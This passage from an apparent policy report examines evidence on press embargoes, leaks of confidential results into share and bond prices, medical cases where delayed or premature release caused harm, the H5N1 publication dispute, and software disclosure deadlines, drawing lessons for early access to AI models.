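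No study compares the same papers with and without an embargo, so the embargo's effect can't be separated from the effects of the press release and the journal's name. A journal could isolate it fairly cheaply. It could randomly split the papers it plans to promote, sending half to reporters under embargo a week early and the other half at the moment of publication, with press releases of the same quality for both groups. Coders could then compare the accuracy and number of the resulting stories.

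### The dispute over pack coverage

Without that experiment, reporters and editors have argued mostly from experience. David Whitehouse, the BBC reporter who got the Martian water story wrong in 2000, wrote in 2007 that many journalists thought embargoes belonged to the past (reprinted in Newswatch's *Science reporting's dark secret*, 2007). In HuffPost UK's *Science's Little Secret*, he called the embargo system a "pernicious interference" that encourages lazy reporting and props up poor correspondents.

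The Science Media Centre, a British organisation that helps journalists cover science, rejected his claim that embargoes produce shoddy journalism. A reply in Knight Science Journalism's *Astronomer discovers 50 year old fact* argued that reporters who know their field are usually ahead of the journals, but conceded that embargoes had made it too easy for others to wait for the next release.

The main defence of embargoes, which Ruth Francis, who ran *Nature*'s press office, made to Cartwright, is that they give reporters time to get stories right. But Peter Wrobel, also of *Nature*, conceded in Kiernan's essay for the APS that most stories don't need even three days. Kiernan's best evidence against the accuracy argument comes from 1996, when news of possible fossils in a Martian meteorite got out before *Science* could publish the paper. *The Mars Meteorite* (2000), his reconstruction of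 the episode from interviews and media reports, found the early coverage largely accurate. The leak about Martian water four years later produced at least one badly wrong story, so reporters can evidently do well or badly without the full embargo period.

In *Does science journalism falter or flourish under embargo?*, the science writer Ed Yong reported on a debate at a 2009 conference of science journalists and concluded that both sides were arguing about the wrong thing. He pointed out that critics kept blaming embargoes for the faults of press releases. Richard Horton, editor of *The Lancet*, had accused reporters of selling their souls to publicity, but an embargo only sets when a story can be published. Reporters copy releases because they have too many stories to write and too few colleagues. Kiernan, when pressed, conceded that the "real problem is not the embargo" but competition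 and deadlines. The exaggeration studies fit Yong's reading, since they measure copying from releases and don't examine timing.

Defenders of embargoes, including the science journalist David Dickson, also argue that a common release time gives poorer newsrooms a fair chance against rivals who could otherwise rush a story out first. Yong's experience supports this a little, since he wrote his blog in his spare time and said that advance notice helped him plan. But Times Higher Education's *Let's break the embargo* noted that the journals' timing suits daily reporters, while big stories are often stale by the time weekly magazines and Sunday papers can run them. None of the studies above measured whether embargoes lead small newsrooms to cover more science or cover it better.

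Both camps predicted that there would be fewer stories about journal articles without embargoes. Yong expected the biggest findings to still get covered, but smaller ones, such as a study of how sticklebacks learn, to disappear from the news. An editorial in Physics World also expected fewer stories, and observed that very few reporters look for news in *Physical Review Letters*, which does not embargo its papers. Kiernan agreed, but called this "an excellent idea" in a radio interview because so many new findings don't hold up. Yong wants the public to have more chances to hear about science, and counting news stories can't settle that disagreement.

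## How often embargoed information leaks: markets and official statistics

When a reporter breaks an embargo by publishing a story, the journal finds out, but it may never know if someone breaks the embargo by buying shares. Enough of these purchases push the price up, so researchers have looked for leaks in share prices from before announcements. *Physicians and Insider Trading* (2015), a review in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, explains that insider trading includes both trading on information that one is expected to keep confidential and supplying it to someone else who trades.

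### Share prices before drug trial results

The simplest test for leaks compares the share prices of companies that later announced good news with those of companies that later announced bad news. If nobody knew the results in advance, the two groups' shares should have moved in much the same way before the announcements.

*Biotechnology stock prices before public announcements* (Overgaard, van den Broek and colleagues, 2000) tracked share prices for 98 biotechnology products in Phase III trials, the large trials that usually decide whether a drug can be sold. Between 120 and 3 trading days before the results became public, shares rose 27% on average if the product later succeeded and fell 4% if it failed, a difference that would almost never arise by chance.

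Rothenstein, Tomlinson and colleagues (2011), in *Company Stock Prices Before and After Public Announcements Related to Oncology Drugs*, found a weaker version of the same pattern for cancer drugs. In the 120 trading days before the announcement, shares rose 13.7% on average for 23 positive trials and fell 0.7% for 36 negative ones. That difference isn't quite significant by the usual standard (P = 0.09), and the margin of error for the positive trials runs from a 2.2% fall to a 29.6% rise. Between the first and second halves of the period, average prices rose 9.4% for positive trials and fell 4.5% for negative ones (P = 0.03). But the researchers added this second comparison after the fact, so its low P value is weaker evidence.

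Later studies used a more careful method called an event study. The researcher estimates how a company's shares normally move with the market, often from about a year of prices, then subtracts that expected movement from the actual one. If a share normally rises 1.5% when the market rises 1%, but rises 4% on such a day, the "abnormal return" is 2.5%. Event studies usually cover only a few days around the news, so a company's slow rise over several months doesn't distort them.

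Studies of clinical trial announcements have found less evidence of leaks. *Stock Market Returns and Clinical Trial Results of Investigational Compounds* (Hwang, 2013) examined 24 announcements by seven large drug companies. Two trading days before the 16 positive announcements, abnormal returns were positive in eight cases, as would be expected by chance. But these companies sell many products, so one trial rarely moves their share prices enough to make trading on a leak profitable. *The reaction of sponsor stock prices to clinical trial outcomes* (Singh and colleagues, 2022) covered 13,807 trial outcomes from companies of all sizes and found no significant abnormal returns on the day before the news. That rules out widespread last-minute trading on leaks, but people who learned a result three weeks earlier could have finished buying by then.

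Cho, Singh and Lo (2024), in *How does news affect biopharma stock prices?*, looked at stock prices in the two days before 503,107 news items about 1,012 companies. They treated a type of news as possibly leaked if prices moved significantly in the same direction before and after it. News of acquisitions and clinical trials met that test, but so would any news that good analysts can predict.

### Leaks, better companies or good forecasts

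Shares in a well-run company with a promising drug may rise for months as investors learn about it, and the company's trial is also more likely to succeed. This probably explains part of the gap in the two older studies, which cover 120 trading days, or nearly six months. For much of that time there were no final results to leak.

Both studies also looked at decisions by the FDA and its advisory panels. If shares in good companies simply rise before the companies succeed, a similar gap should appear there. Rothenstein and colleagues found no significant difference, but they had only nine negative decisions and 41 positive ones, so they could easily have missed one. In the study by Overgaard and colleagues, shares rose 27% before successful panel reviews and 13% before unsuccessful ones, a gap that could be due to chance. Shares also rose 27% before successful trial results, which looks more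 like good companies doing well than two equally large leaks.

However, The Seattle Times found at least 26 cases in which doctors had leaked confidential details of continuing drug research to Wall Street firms. In 24 of them, the firm sent selected clients a report advising them whether to buy or sell. Doctors can see patients improve or fall ill long before the final results exist, so leaks like these could move prices months before those results. The share-price studies can't show how much of the early movement the leaks caused.

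### The cancer society's abstract book

The American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) used to send out a book of abstracts about a month before its annual meeting so that doctors could plan which talks to attend. Mike Becker, an analyst in Chicago, traced the shares of companies that had presented good results from 1996 to 1999 and found rises of up to 159% in the days before the meeting. He named this "the ASCO effect". BioCentury's *Ebb & Flow* reported that 11 of 15 companies presenting data at one meeting had risen in the month before it, while its biotechnology index fell. But it attributed the gains to fund managers buying ahead of a known event, which they can do without seeing an abstract.

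In 2002 the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) printed a notice in its book of abstracts forbidding readers to trade on the abstracts or pass them to people who would. The Cancer Letter's *ASCO Releases Abstracts To 25,000, But Adds Warning On Stock Trading* (2002) reports that recipients didn't have to sign anything, because the society thought 26,000 forms would be unmanageable. ASCO began sending out the books on 11 April, and one financial analyst had the abstracts by 12 April.

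By then a contractor had mistakenly posted some abstracts in the members' area of the website. ASCO estimated that a few people had seen less than 10% of them. Genentech's shares fell 12% in a day because investors thought an early trial of its cancer drug Avastin showed toxic effects. The shares then began to recover. ASCO had always argued that early readers could easily misjudge the abstracts because they were preliminary and about six months old by the time of the meeting.

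Reporters received no abstracts until they arrived at the meeting. In 2001 ASCO barred Adam Feuerstein of the financial news service TheStreet.com for quoting analysts' reports, some of which reproduced whole abstracts. The embargo therefore kept the news from small investors while professionals traded on it.

ASCO then stopped sending the book early. The Cancer Letter's *ASCO Ends Early Distribution Of Abstracts* (2003) explains that the notice had failed because some attendees were market analysts or were willing to share the abstracts. The society also let reporters publish at the start of a session instead of the end, since even an hour's delay helped traders in the room.

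By 2007 ASCO was again giving 24,000 doctors early access to its abstracts. Within days of that year's early release, ImClone's shares had fallen more than 9% and Regeneron's almost 15%, while Onyx's had risen almost 10%, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in *Son of the "Drug Secrets" Story* (2007). Jay Markowitz, an analyst at the investment firm T. Rowe Price, told Marketplace (2007) that ASCO should release the abstracts to everyone or to no one.

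In 2008 the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) chose to release its meeting abstracts to everyone at once. According to OncLive's *ASCO Policy Change Creates Massive Avalanche of Pre-Meeting Data* (2008), it posted them at 9 p.m. on 15 May, about two weeks before the meeting and hours after the stock market had closed. In *Mass of cancer research put online* (Babin, 2008), Kevin Schulman of Duke University objected that investors would now trade on partial data, and said ASCO should release the studies only to people at the event. Shares still jump when the abstracts come out, but everyone can now see the same text at the same time. Allogene Therapeutics rose nearly 30% on one such day, according to BioPharma Dive.

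Before the scheduled release, ASCO rules bar authors, sponsors and journalists from trading on the results or giving them to people who might. A company may disclose a result early if securities law requires it, as long as it tells ASCO first and reveals no more than necessary.

The 2002 case doesn't yield a leak rate, but it is consistent with the invented rate in the worked model of launch windows, 0.0001 per recipient per day. At that rate, 25,000 recipients would produce an average of 2.5 leaks a day, with a 92% chance of at least one on the first day. The case would also fit a rate several times higher, and these recipients had money to gain and had signed nothing. The worked model counted organisations, but a company that gives 500 engineers early access to an AI model may be closer to 500 recipients than to one.

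### Official statistics

Economic figures give a cleaner test because agencies release them at an exact minute every month. In *Price Drift before U.S. Macroeconomic News* (2019), Alexander Kurov and colleagues examined the prices of share and government bond futures around American announcements. Of the 21 kinds of announcement that moved markets, seven showed signs of informed trading beforehand. Prices began to move in the right direction about half an hour before the release, and this early movement made up about half of the total on average. The economists suspected a mixture of leaks and better forecasting by traders who collect their own data.

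In *Can Information Be Locked Up?* (2016), Gennaro Bernile, Jianfeng Hu and Yuehua Tang tried to distinguish leaks from good forecasting. They looked at the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, which the Fed used to give reporters under embargo shortly before the announcement. Trading in share futures leaned in the right direction only after reporters had received the decision. Good forecasters would have no particular reason to start trading then, so the timing suggests a leak. They found no such sign before the monthly jobs figures.

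An official can also leak information about a figure without stating it. On 1 June 2018, President Trump, who had been briefed on the jobs report, tweeted more than an hour before its release that he was looking forward to seeing the numbers. Traders correctly took this to mean that the numbers were good, and government bond yields rose.

In June 2017 John Pullinger, then head of the UK's Office for National Statistics, decided to end ministers' and officials' early access to its figures from 1 July. He judged that the damage to public trust outweighed the benefit of letting them prepare. In a later paper, *Drift Begone!*, Kurov and two colleagues found that the pound had tended to move in the right direction before British releases, and that this stopped after the access ended. Traders were still forecasting the same figures, so better forecasting is a poor explanation for the earlier pattern.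 The change was close to an experiment, and it is stronger evidence of leaks than anything in the drug studies, although it is only one change in one country.

The US Department of Labor's inspector general found that some news services in the department's lock-ups for reporters were giving high-speed traders an advantage at the moment of release. The department banned computers from the room in 2020 and ended the lock-ups later that year.

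### Trading on early access to AI models

People who try a frontier model weeks before its launch learn whether the developer has pulled ahead of its rivals, which matters to investors if the developer is a listed company. Anthropic became one on 19 November 2026, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Early users may also be able to tell which listed software companies the model could hurt. A release can affect other kinds of companies too. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January 2025, a week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable open-weight model.

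A listed developer also has a legal duty that ASCO didn't have. Regulation Fair Disclosure, a US rule, requires public companies to give important information to all investors at once, and The Cancer Letter noted that it does not cover non-profit associations. The rule has an exception for people who expressly agree to keep the information confidential, so a developer can brief early recipients who make that promise.

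A promise of secrecy may not stop people with early access from trading. In 2009 a federal judge in Texas dismissed an insider trading case against the investor Mark Cuban because, in the judge's view, he had agreed to keep a company's plans secret but not to refrain from selling its shares. An appeals court revived the case without settling that question, and a jury cleared Cuban in 2013. An access agreement therefore ought to forbid trading explicitly, as ASCO's policy does, and the ban should cover shares in the developer's competitors and suppliers as well as the developer. Developers rarely publish these contracts, so outsiders can't tell how many include such a ban. The STOCK Act of 2012 already forbids federal officials who test a model from trading on non-public information from their work, but that part of the law does not cover trusted partners in private companies.

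A tip to a trader does much less damage to security than a leak of the model itself, because someone who buys Anthropic shares on a tip about its next model still can't use the model to attack a hospital. The share-price evidence probably overstates the risk to defenders, since far more people would be tempted to make money from a secret than to help an attacker. But suspicion of trading can still end early access for everyone. ASCO withdrew the abstract book from all its members in 2003, most of whom only wanted to plan their trip, and the British statistics office stopped briefing officials without identifying anyone who had leaked.

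AI developers are better placed than ASCO was to investigate leaks. After the 2002 website mistake, ASCO had to work out from passwords who had opened which abstracts. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can record who used it and when, and a securities regulator could compare those records with trades made before the launch. Regulators could also repeat the British comparison by checking whether share prices move in the right direction more often before launches with early access than before launches without it.

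## What waiting cost in medicine, and what early release cost: case histories

The cancer society's early readers made money from secret information. In other cases, patients may have been worse off because their doctors learned of a finding late. The best-documented examples of such delays are in medicine, which also has several cases in which researchers announced something too soon and others acted on it.

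### Aspirin, 1988

In the 1980s about 22,000 male American doctors took either aspirin or a placebo every other day, to see whether aspirin prevents heart attacks. The researchers stopped the trial early, on 18 December 1987, because the answer was clear. By then 104 men on aspirin had had a heart attack, compared with 189 on the placebo. NEJM scheduled the report for its issue of 28 January 1988.

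Newsrooms received each issue on a Monday and promised to hold their stories until 6 p.m. on Wednesday, according to Time's *A Journal's Headache*. Reuters sent out the aspirin story on the Tuesday, about 36 hours early. The agency said a business reporter in Washington had learned of the result independently and didn't know about the embargo, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reuters Challenges Medical Periodical’s Rules on News Stories*. Other newspapers then saw no point in waiting. Arnold Relman, the journal's editor, stopped sending Reuters early copies for six months. A Reuters executive replied that the agency would get copies elsewhere and, without an agreement, would no longer be bound by the embargo.

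Herbert Scheinberg, a professor of medicine who had taken part in the trial, was angry about a longer delay. He told the Los Angeles Times that people with heart disease might have benefited from starting aspirin six weeks earlier, and he accused the journal of protecting its place on the evening news. Relman called this "simply nonsense" and said that other experts had to examine the findings first.

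In the trial, aspirin prevented 85 heart attacks among about 11,000 men over nearly five years. At that rate, a million similar men who started taking it six weeks sooner would have had roughly 190 fewer heart attacks, and perhaps a few more strokes caused by bleeding. Scheinberg's example was weak because the trial tested men who had not had a heart attack, and US regulators had already approved aspirin for heart attack survivors in 1985. The benefit for healthy people has also come to look smaller. In 2022 the panel that advises American doctors on prevention recommended that people aged 60 or over not start taking aspirin to prevent a first heart attack.

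The embargo accounted for only the last two or three days of the wait. The researchers and the journal spent the rest writing, checking and printing the report, and 41 days is fast for a large trial.

### Steroids for AIDS-related pneumonia, 1990

The delay two years later was longer, and the patients were much sicker. *Pneumocystis* pneumonia was a leading cause of death among people with AIDS. Doctors suspected that steroids, which reduce inflammation, would help people survive the first days of treatment, but feared that the drugs would further weaken patients' failing immune systems.

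In May 1990 an expert panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the University of California reviewed the trials and recommended steroids for AIDS patients with moderate or severe Pneumocystis pneumonia. NEJM published the panel's statement on 22 November, about six months later. The main trial, *A controlled trial of early adjunctive treatment with corticosteroids* (1990), appeared in the same issue. About 11% of its patients who received steroids died within a month, compared with 23% of the others.

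So for every 1,000 such patients whose doctors would have followed the advice, a delay meant roughly 120 more deaths. Nobody knows how many patients that was, since some doctors were already using steroids. They had some published evidence for doing so. In July the *Annals of Internal Medicine* had printed a smaller trial, *Corticosteroids prevent early deterioration in patients with moderately severe Pneumocystis carinii pneumonia* (1990), in which patients who took steroids could also exercise more a week and a month later. But in the same issue, Kovacs and Masur argued in an editorial, *Are corticosteroids beneficial as adjunctive therapy for pneumocystis pneumonia in AIDS?* (1990), that doctors needed better trials before changing their treatment. The panel had reviewed better trials two months earlier, but readers of the editorial couldn't have known that.

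The NIH wrote to doctors in October, and in November the *New York Times* reported that the agency had held back the news for five months. Critics blamed the Ingelfinger rule, under which the *New England Journal of Medicine* could refuse to publish findings that had already come out elsewhere. The rule probably explains part of the delay, since the researchers wanted to publish in that journal.

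But the rule didn't force the NIH to wait. Earlier that year, another AIDS trial had shown that a drug called fluconazole prevented relapses of a brain infection as well as the standard treatment did, and was less toxic. The NIH's infectious disease institute immediately sent a note to about 18,000 doctors and issued a press release a week later. Relman said afterwards that he would not have blocked such a release. The agency could have done the same for steroids in May, so it bears much of the responsibility for the delay.

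### Altman's critique and the first exceptions

The aspirin and steroid disputes led the NIH to hold a conference on journals and the release of research. *Time* headlined its report "Delays That Can Cause Death". According to *Strong Medicine*, Wehrwein's 1998 profile of NEJM, Relman told the meeting that the journal would not object if the government reviewed a study and decided to release it before publication. Later that year his successor, Jerome Kassirer, and the executive editor, Marcia Angell, put the policy in writing, saying they would defer to the NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) when those agencies thought a finding had immediate implications for public health. Bioethics Today's *Electronic Preprints and the Ingelfinger Rule* lists other exceptions, including testimony to government committees and, by special arrangement, other research on urgent public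 health matters.

The journal used this flexibility in 1997. Doctors had found damaged heart valves in patients taking fen-phen, a combination of diet drugs, and NEJM let them announce it in July, seven weeks before their paper appeared. The early announcement warned patients, and according to Wehrwein, the publicity also led other doctors to report more cases to the FDA, which took diet drugs off the market that September.

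Lawrence Altman, a doctor who reported on medicine for the *New York Times*, thought that exceptions were not enough, and he argued against the rule in *The Ingelfinger rule, embargoes, and journal peer review* (1996), a two-part article in *The Lancet*. The rule's defenders say that early reports may be wrong because reviewers haven't checked them. Altman answered that peer review has many limitations, which editors seldom discuss openly. He regarded it as a form of editing that the public had learned to treat as a guarantee. He also thought the rule had commercial origins, since Ingelfinger announced it after two free publications for doctors had already printed details of a study in his journal.

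Altman also reported that the rule affected what scientists told each other. Nathaniel Landau had planned to tell an international AIDS meeting in Vancouver about an important finding on how HIV enters white blood cells. He dropped the talk because the editors of *Cell*, which was about to publish the work, told him he shouldn't give it. NEJM's version of the rule had always allowed such talks, but a researcher has to satisfy the editor who holds the paper. Angell replied, fairly, that some researchers cite the rule because they don't want to talk to reporters.

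Altman had an interest in looser rules, since reporters gain from them, and his evidence consists of individual cases. But the cases consistently show that scientists kept quiet about more than the written rules required. An outside tester who finds something dangerous in an unreleased AI model, and has signed a confidentiality agreement with its developer, would have similar reasons to stay quiet. A clause that names who may release an urgent finding, and when, would help only if testers knew about it and trusted it.

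### SARS, H1N1 influenza, Ebola and Zika

Epidemics end, so researchers can count how many studies came out in time to be useful. Xing, Hejblum and colleagues (2010), in *Anatomy of the Epidemiological Literature on the 2003 SARS Outbreaks*, collected 311 studies of the disease in Hong Kong and Toronto. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the last chain of infection broken on 5 July 2003. By then researchers had submitted only 34 of the 157 papers with a known submission date (22%). Journals had accepted 14 of the 185 with a known acceptance date (8%) and published 21 of the 311 (7%). The median submission date was 27 February 2004, almost eight months after the outbreak ended.

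Most of the delay in publishing SARS research came before submission, while researchers designed studies, gathered data and wrote. Journals accepted SARS papers submitted during the epidemic a median of about 106 days faster than other papers from the same issues, then took about 63 fewer days to publish them. More prestigious journals may have rejected some of the papers first, but Xing and colleagues had dates only for the journal that finally published each one.

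Health agencies published much faster than journals. Their bulletins carried 29 reports on the two outbreaks, 20 of them before the end of the epidemic, and the earliest came out two days after the WHO's first alert. They mostly gave case counts, descriptions of symptoms and control policies. These reports didn't replace the journal studies, but they suggest that simple, urgent facts can be published separately from the full analysis.

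During the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, Canadian researchers found signs that people who had received the previous winter's flu vaccine were more likely to fall ill with the new strain. According to the editorial *Journals, Academics, and Pandemics* (2010), *PLoS Medicine* received their paper on 2 November 2009, after another journal had rejected it, and published it on 6 April 2010. In autumn 2009, health officials who had heard about the results informally had to decide whether to change their vaccination plans, using data that most other scientists couldn't examine. The journal's editors admitted that they had been slow, but said that a finding this controversial needed careful review.

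The officials got their warning in time, but outsiders couldn't check it or judge the decisions based on it. Any early access for a selected few has this problem.

By the time of the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, researchers could avoid the wait by posting preprints on several websites. Johansson, Reich and colleagues (2018), in *Preprints*, found 75 preprints on Ebola and 174 on Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause birth defects. They matched 45 of the Ebola preprints and 84 of the Zika ones to later journal articles. In both epidemics the median preprint came out about 150 days before the journal version, and more than three quarters appeared over 100 days earlier. Nearly half of the matched Zika preprints contained new data, compared with 7% for Ebola.

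But only 2.7% of the journal articles on Ebola and 3.8% of those on Zika had appeared as preprints. Johansson and colleagues thought most scientists either didn't realise they could post their work or feared journals would then refuse to publish it. The 150-day lead was also measured only on preprints that a journal eventually published. Half of the Zika preprints had not appeared in a journal by the end of the count, and some of those may have been wrong.

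### The exception for emergencies, and COVID-19

In September 2015 the WHO brought scientists, funders, companies and journal editors to Geneva to discuss what had gone wrong during the Ebola epidemic. Some gene-sequencing groups had released their virus data within days of getting samples, and the teams testing two vaccines had exchanged results faster than ever before, but information on the spread of the disease was slow to come out at first. Participants reported that researchers still feared losing the chance to publish if they released their findings early. *Developing Global Norms for Sharing Data and Results during Public Health Emergencies* (Modjarrad, Moorthy et al., 2016) reports that editors from leading journals replied that early disclosure in an emergency would not count against a paper. Participants also agreed that anyone who refuses to share data in an emergency should have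 to explain why, and that researchers should check their preliminary results before releasing them.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many journals follow, then added the exception to its rules. *Data sharing in public health emergencies* (Dye, Bartolomeos and colleagues, 2016) explains that the exception covers information critical to public health during an emergency that the WHO has declared. The WHO's own journal also promised to post every Zika manuscript within 24 hours of submission, before peer review was complete. If no journal accepted a paper, the WHO would keep it available as a working paper, so authors risked nothing by posting. In February 2016 more than 30 journals and funders signed a similar statement.

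The statement may not have changed much. Articles from publishers that signed it were more likely to have had a preprint than articles from those that didn't (7.8% against 1.7%), but the gap existed before the statement too. The publishers that signed were probably the ones that already accepted preprints.

COVID-19 was a much bigger test. Khanali, Malekpour and Kolahi (2021), in *Improved dynamics of sharing research findings in the COVID-19 epidemic*, measured how long it took for the number of indexed papers on each virus to rise clearly above its normal level. For COVID-19 this took three weeks from official notice of the outbreak, compared with two months for SARS and four for Ebola. The comparison is rough because they counted by the week for COVID-19 and by the month for the others, but the improvement is too large for the counting to explain.

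The exception is harder to credit for the rise, which began in the week of 19 January 2020, because the exception did not formally apply until the WHO declared an emergency on 30 January. Editors and researchers may have expected a declaration, or the habits formed after Ebola may already have spread. Preprints did become normal. By one count, researchers released about 125,000 papers on COVID-19 in the first ten months, including more than 30,000 preprints.

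A second steroid trial best shows the change. In 2020 researchers at Oxford tested dexamethasone on hospital patients with COVID-19. They stopped enrolling patients in the dexamethasone part of the trial on 8 June, and on 16 June they announced that the drug cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The British health service adopted it that day, and NEJM still published the results on 17 July. In 1990 doctors had waited about five months for official word of a comparable benefit.

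Releasing findings early also did harm. In March 2020 a French group reported that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, cleared the coronavirus from patients' noses and throats. The group had treated 26 people but left six out of the analysis, including three who had gone into intensive care and one who had died. President Trump promoted the drug within days, and the FDA authorised its emergency use on 28 March. Large trials found no benefit, and the FDA withdrew the authorisation in June.

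Stricter rules on prior publication would not have prevented this, because a journal had accepted the French paper about a day after receiving it. Slower review by an elite journal was not a reliable safeguard either. In May *The Lancet* published a large study suggesting that hydroxychloroquine increased deaths, and the WHO paused its trial of the drug. Three of the four researchers retracted the study two weeks later because they couldn't verify the data.

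### Cold fusion and water on Mars

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion, the reaction that powers the sun, in a jar at room temperature. Cartwright recounts that Fleischmann had unwittingly given details to a reporter from the *Financial Times*, which ran the story a day early. The leak made little difference because the university was about to announce the result.

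Other laboratories rushed to repeat the experiment, at first without a full description of the method, and most of them failed. Within about two weeks the Utah legislature had set aside $5 million for the work. By November a US Department of Energy panel had found the evidence unconvincing. This paper, too, went through peer review, though a quick one, before a chemistry journal published it on 10 April.

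An agreement to wait had broken down shortly before the announcement. Steven Jones, a physicist at nearby Brigham Young University who was working on a related idea, believed that the two teams would send their papers to *Nature* together on 24 March, but Utah held its press conference the day before. Credit and possible patents were at stake, and neither team could be sure that the other would wait. Two AI developers who agreed informally to delay their launches would have the same worry, with far more money involved.

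The early reports of water on Mars in 2000, including the BBC's mistaken story about brackish water, did much less damage. The news appeared on a specialist website on a Monday and reached the BBC and *USA Today* within two days. NASA then moved its press conference forward, and *Science* put the paper online. Readers had a wrong idea about Mars for a few days, and nobody had much reason to act on it. People acted on the cold fusion and hydroxychloroquine claims almost at once, and it took months to undo those decisions.

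### The bird flu papers, 2011 and 2012

In these cases the dispute was over when to publish, but with two papers on bird flu, officials asked whether journals should publish some details at all. The H5N1 strain had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin made altered versions of the virus, including a hybrid containing one of its genes, that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In August 2011 Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

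The NIH, which had paid for the work, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers that autumn. The board advises the US government and cannot forbid publication. In December it recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the methods and specific mutations, so that nobody could use the papers to repeat the work. The government would find a way to give the full details to scientists and health officials with a legitimate need.

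Nobody built that system in time. Officials would have had to decide which of the world's flu laboratories qualified, and export control and freedom of information laws complicated the task. Some of the information was already public because Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September. In January 2012 the leading flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. A WHO meeting in February, attended mostly by flu specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

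The board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Its members had heard that the details would help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, and that the papers wouldn't immediately enable someone to cause harm. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained that the NIH had chosen speakers who favoured publication. Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government, which he got in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, about eight and a half months after he submitted it, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June, nearly ten months after submission.

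The board's first proposal resembles a restricted release of an AI model. A developer can carry it out more easily, because it can cut off a user who breaks the terms, while a laboratory that receives a list of mutations has it for good. But someone still has to decide who counts as a legitimate user, and unless that is settled beforehand, deciding can take longer than the delay lasts, as happened in the H5N1 review. That review also began only after the experiments were done and the papers written. In March 2012, the US government issued a policy requiring its agencies to look for such risks in research they were funding, before there were papers to publish.

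### How often these harms happen

All of these cases are known because somebody complained or something went visibly wrong. Wehrwein reports that NEJM published about 250 research papers a year in the late 1990s, which would make about 2,500 over the decade from 1988. He describes four disputes or special decisions about timing in that period: the aspirin trial, an army AIDS vaccine, a beta carotene trial and fen-phen. Four in 2,500 probably understates how often timing is a problem for urgent findings, because most papers contain nothing urgent and a delay that no reporter heard about would not be counted. Early releases that turned out to be correct are also easy to miss, because they cause no scandal.

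The epidemic studies avoid this problem because their researchers counted every paper they could find on a disease. But the studies measure how late the information was, not how many people would have lived if it had come earlier. Someone could estimate that for clinical trials by listing every trial that changed official treatment advice over ten years, then recording when the researchers had their result, when doctors could first read it, and how many patients received the older treatment in between. Public trial registries hold many of these dates.

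There is no comparable way to estimate the effect of delaying the H5N1 papers. Nobody is known to have used them to make a weapon, but that might also have been true if the journals had printed every detail in 2011 or had never printed them.

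## What software security has measured about disclosure deadlines

Nobody can measure the harm that delaying the H5N1 papers prevented, but software flaws are better documented. Each has a date when someone reported it and a date when its maker released a patch. For a few flaws, researchers also know when the attacks began and how long users took to install the patch.

### Whether publication speeds up patches

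In the economic model described earlier, a maker patches sooner once a flaw is public. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* by comparing how quickly makers patched flaws before and after the flaws became public. On any given day, a maker that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. Makers also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects patched faster than companies.

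The raw data look less favourable to publicity. Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software engineering data, plotted the share of flaws from 2001 to 2003 that remained unpatched over time, and the curves did not fit the popular belief that publicity brings faster patches. Both results could be right, because people may report the most dangerous flaws privately and makers may rush to fix those whatever the rules. Arora and colleagues accounted for severity, so their estimate is the better one, but it does not come from a randomised experiment.

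Project Zero, the Google team that gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, has kept the longest public record of disclosure deadlines. It counted 1,927 flaws between February 2015, when it added a 14-day grace period, and July 2025. Makers fixed 1,629 of them (85%) within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period. The team published the remaining 60 (3%) without a patch. For over a decade before Project Zero existed, its researchers had let makers set the disclosure date. Many fixes took more than six months, and some flaws were never fixed.

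The team had no comparison group, and the makers it reports to are an unusual set, most of them large. Its best evidence that deadlines speed up responses is that one maker responded 40% faster over seven years of reports on the same product. Some of the speed may also come from delaying work on other people's reports, because the team acknowledges that some makers put its reports ahead of those without a deadline.

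### Announcing a report without describing the flaw

Since July 2025, Project Zero has been testing early announcements that name the maker and the product but leave out the technical details. Companies that build the faulty component into their own products can then ask for the fix and prepare to ship it.

The results so far are mixed. Google Project Zero's public tracker, *Reporting Transparency*, lists 46 reports from 2026 that had passed their 90-day deadline by 3 November. Makers fixed 37 of the flaws on time (80%) and three more within the next two weeks. Six were still open, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products, including three Pixel flaws that dated from March. Makers missed the deadline more often on reports from June to December 2025, in about a third of cases. *Reporting Transparency 2025* shows that three flaws in BigWave, another Google product, took about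 200 days to fix.

These numbers are small and cover different products from the earlier ones, but they show no sign that early announcements speed up patches. They are also not yet enough to tell whether users get protection sooner, which was the trial's aim. Makers had fixed 57 of the flaws from 2026, but the team knew when the fix first reached a user's device for only 11 of them. In one earlier case, Samsung fixed an image-processing flaw on 7 October 2025, and the fix reached a phone three weeks later.

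In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) liked the pressure the trial added on makers but worried that an announcement with no indication of severity could cause needless panic. He also pointed out that Google gains when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. On the tracker, though, Google's record has been worse than its competitors'.

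### Heartbleed, 2014

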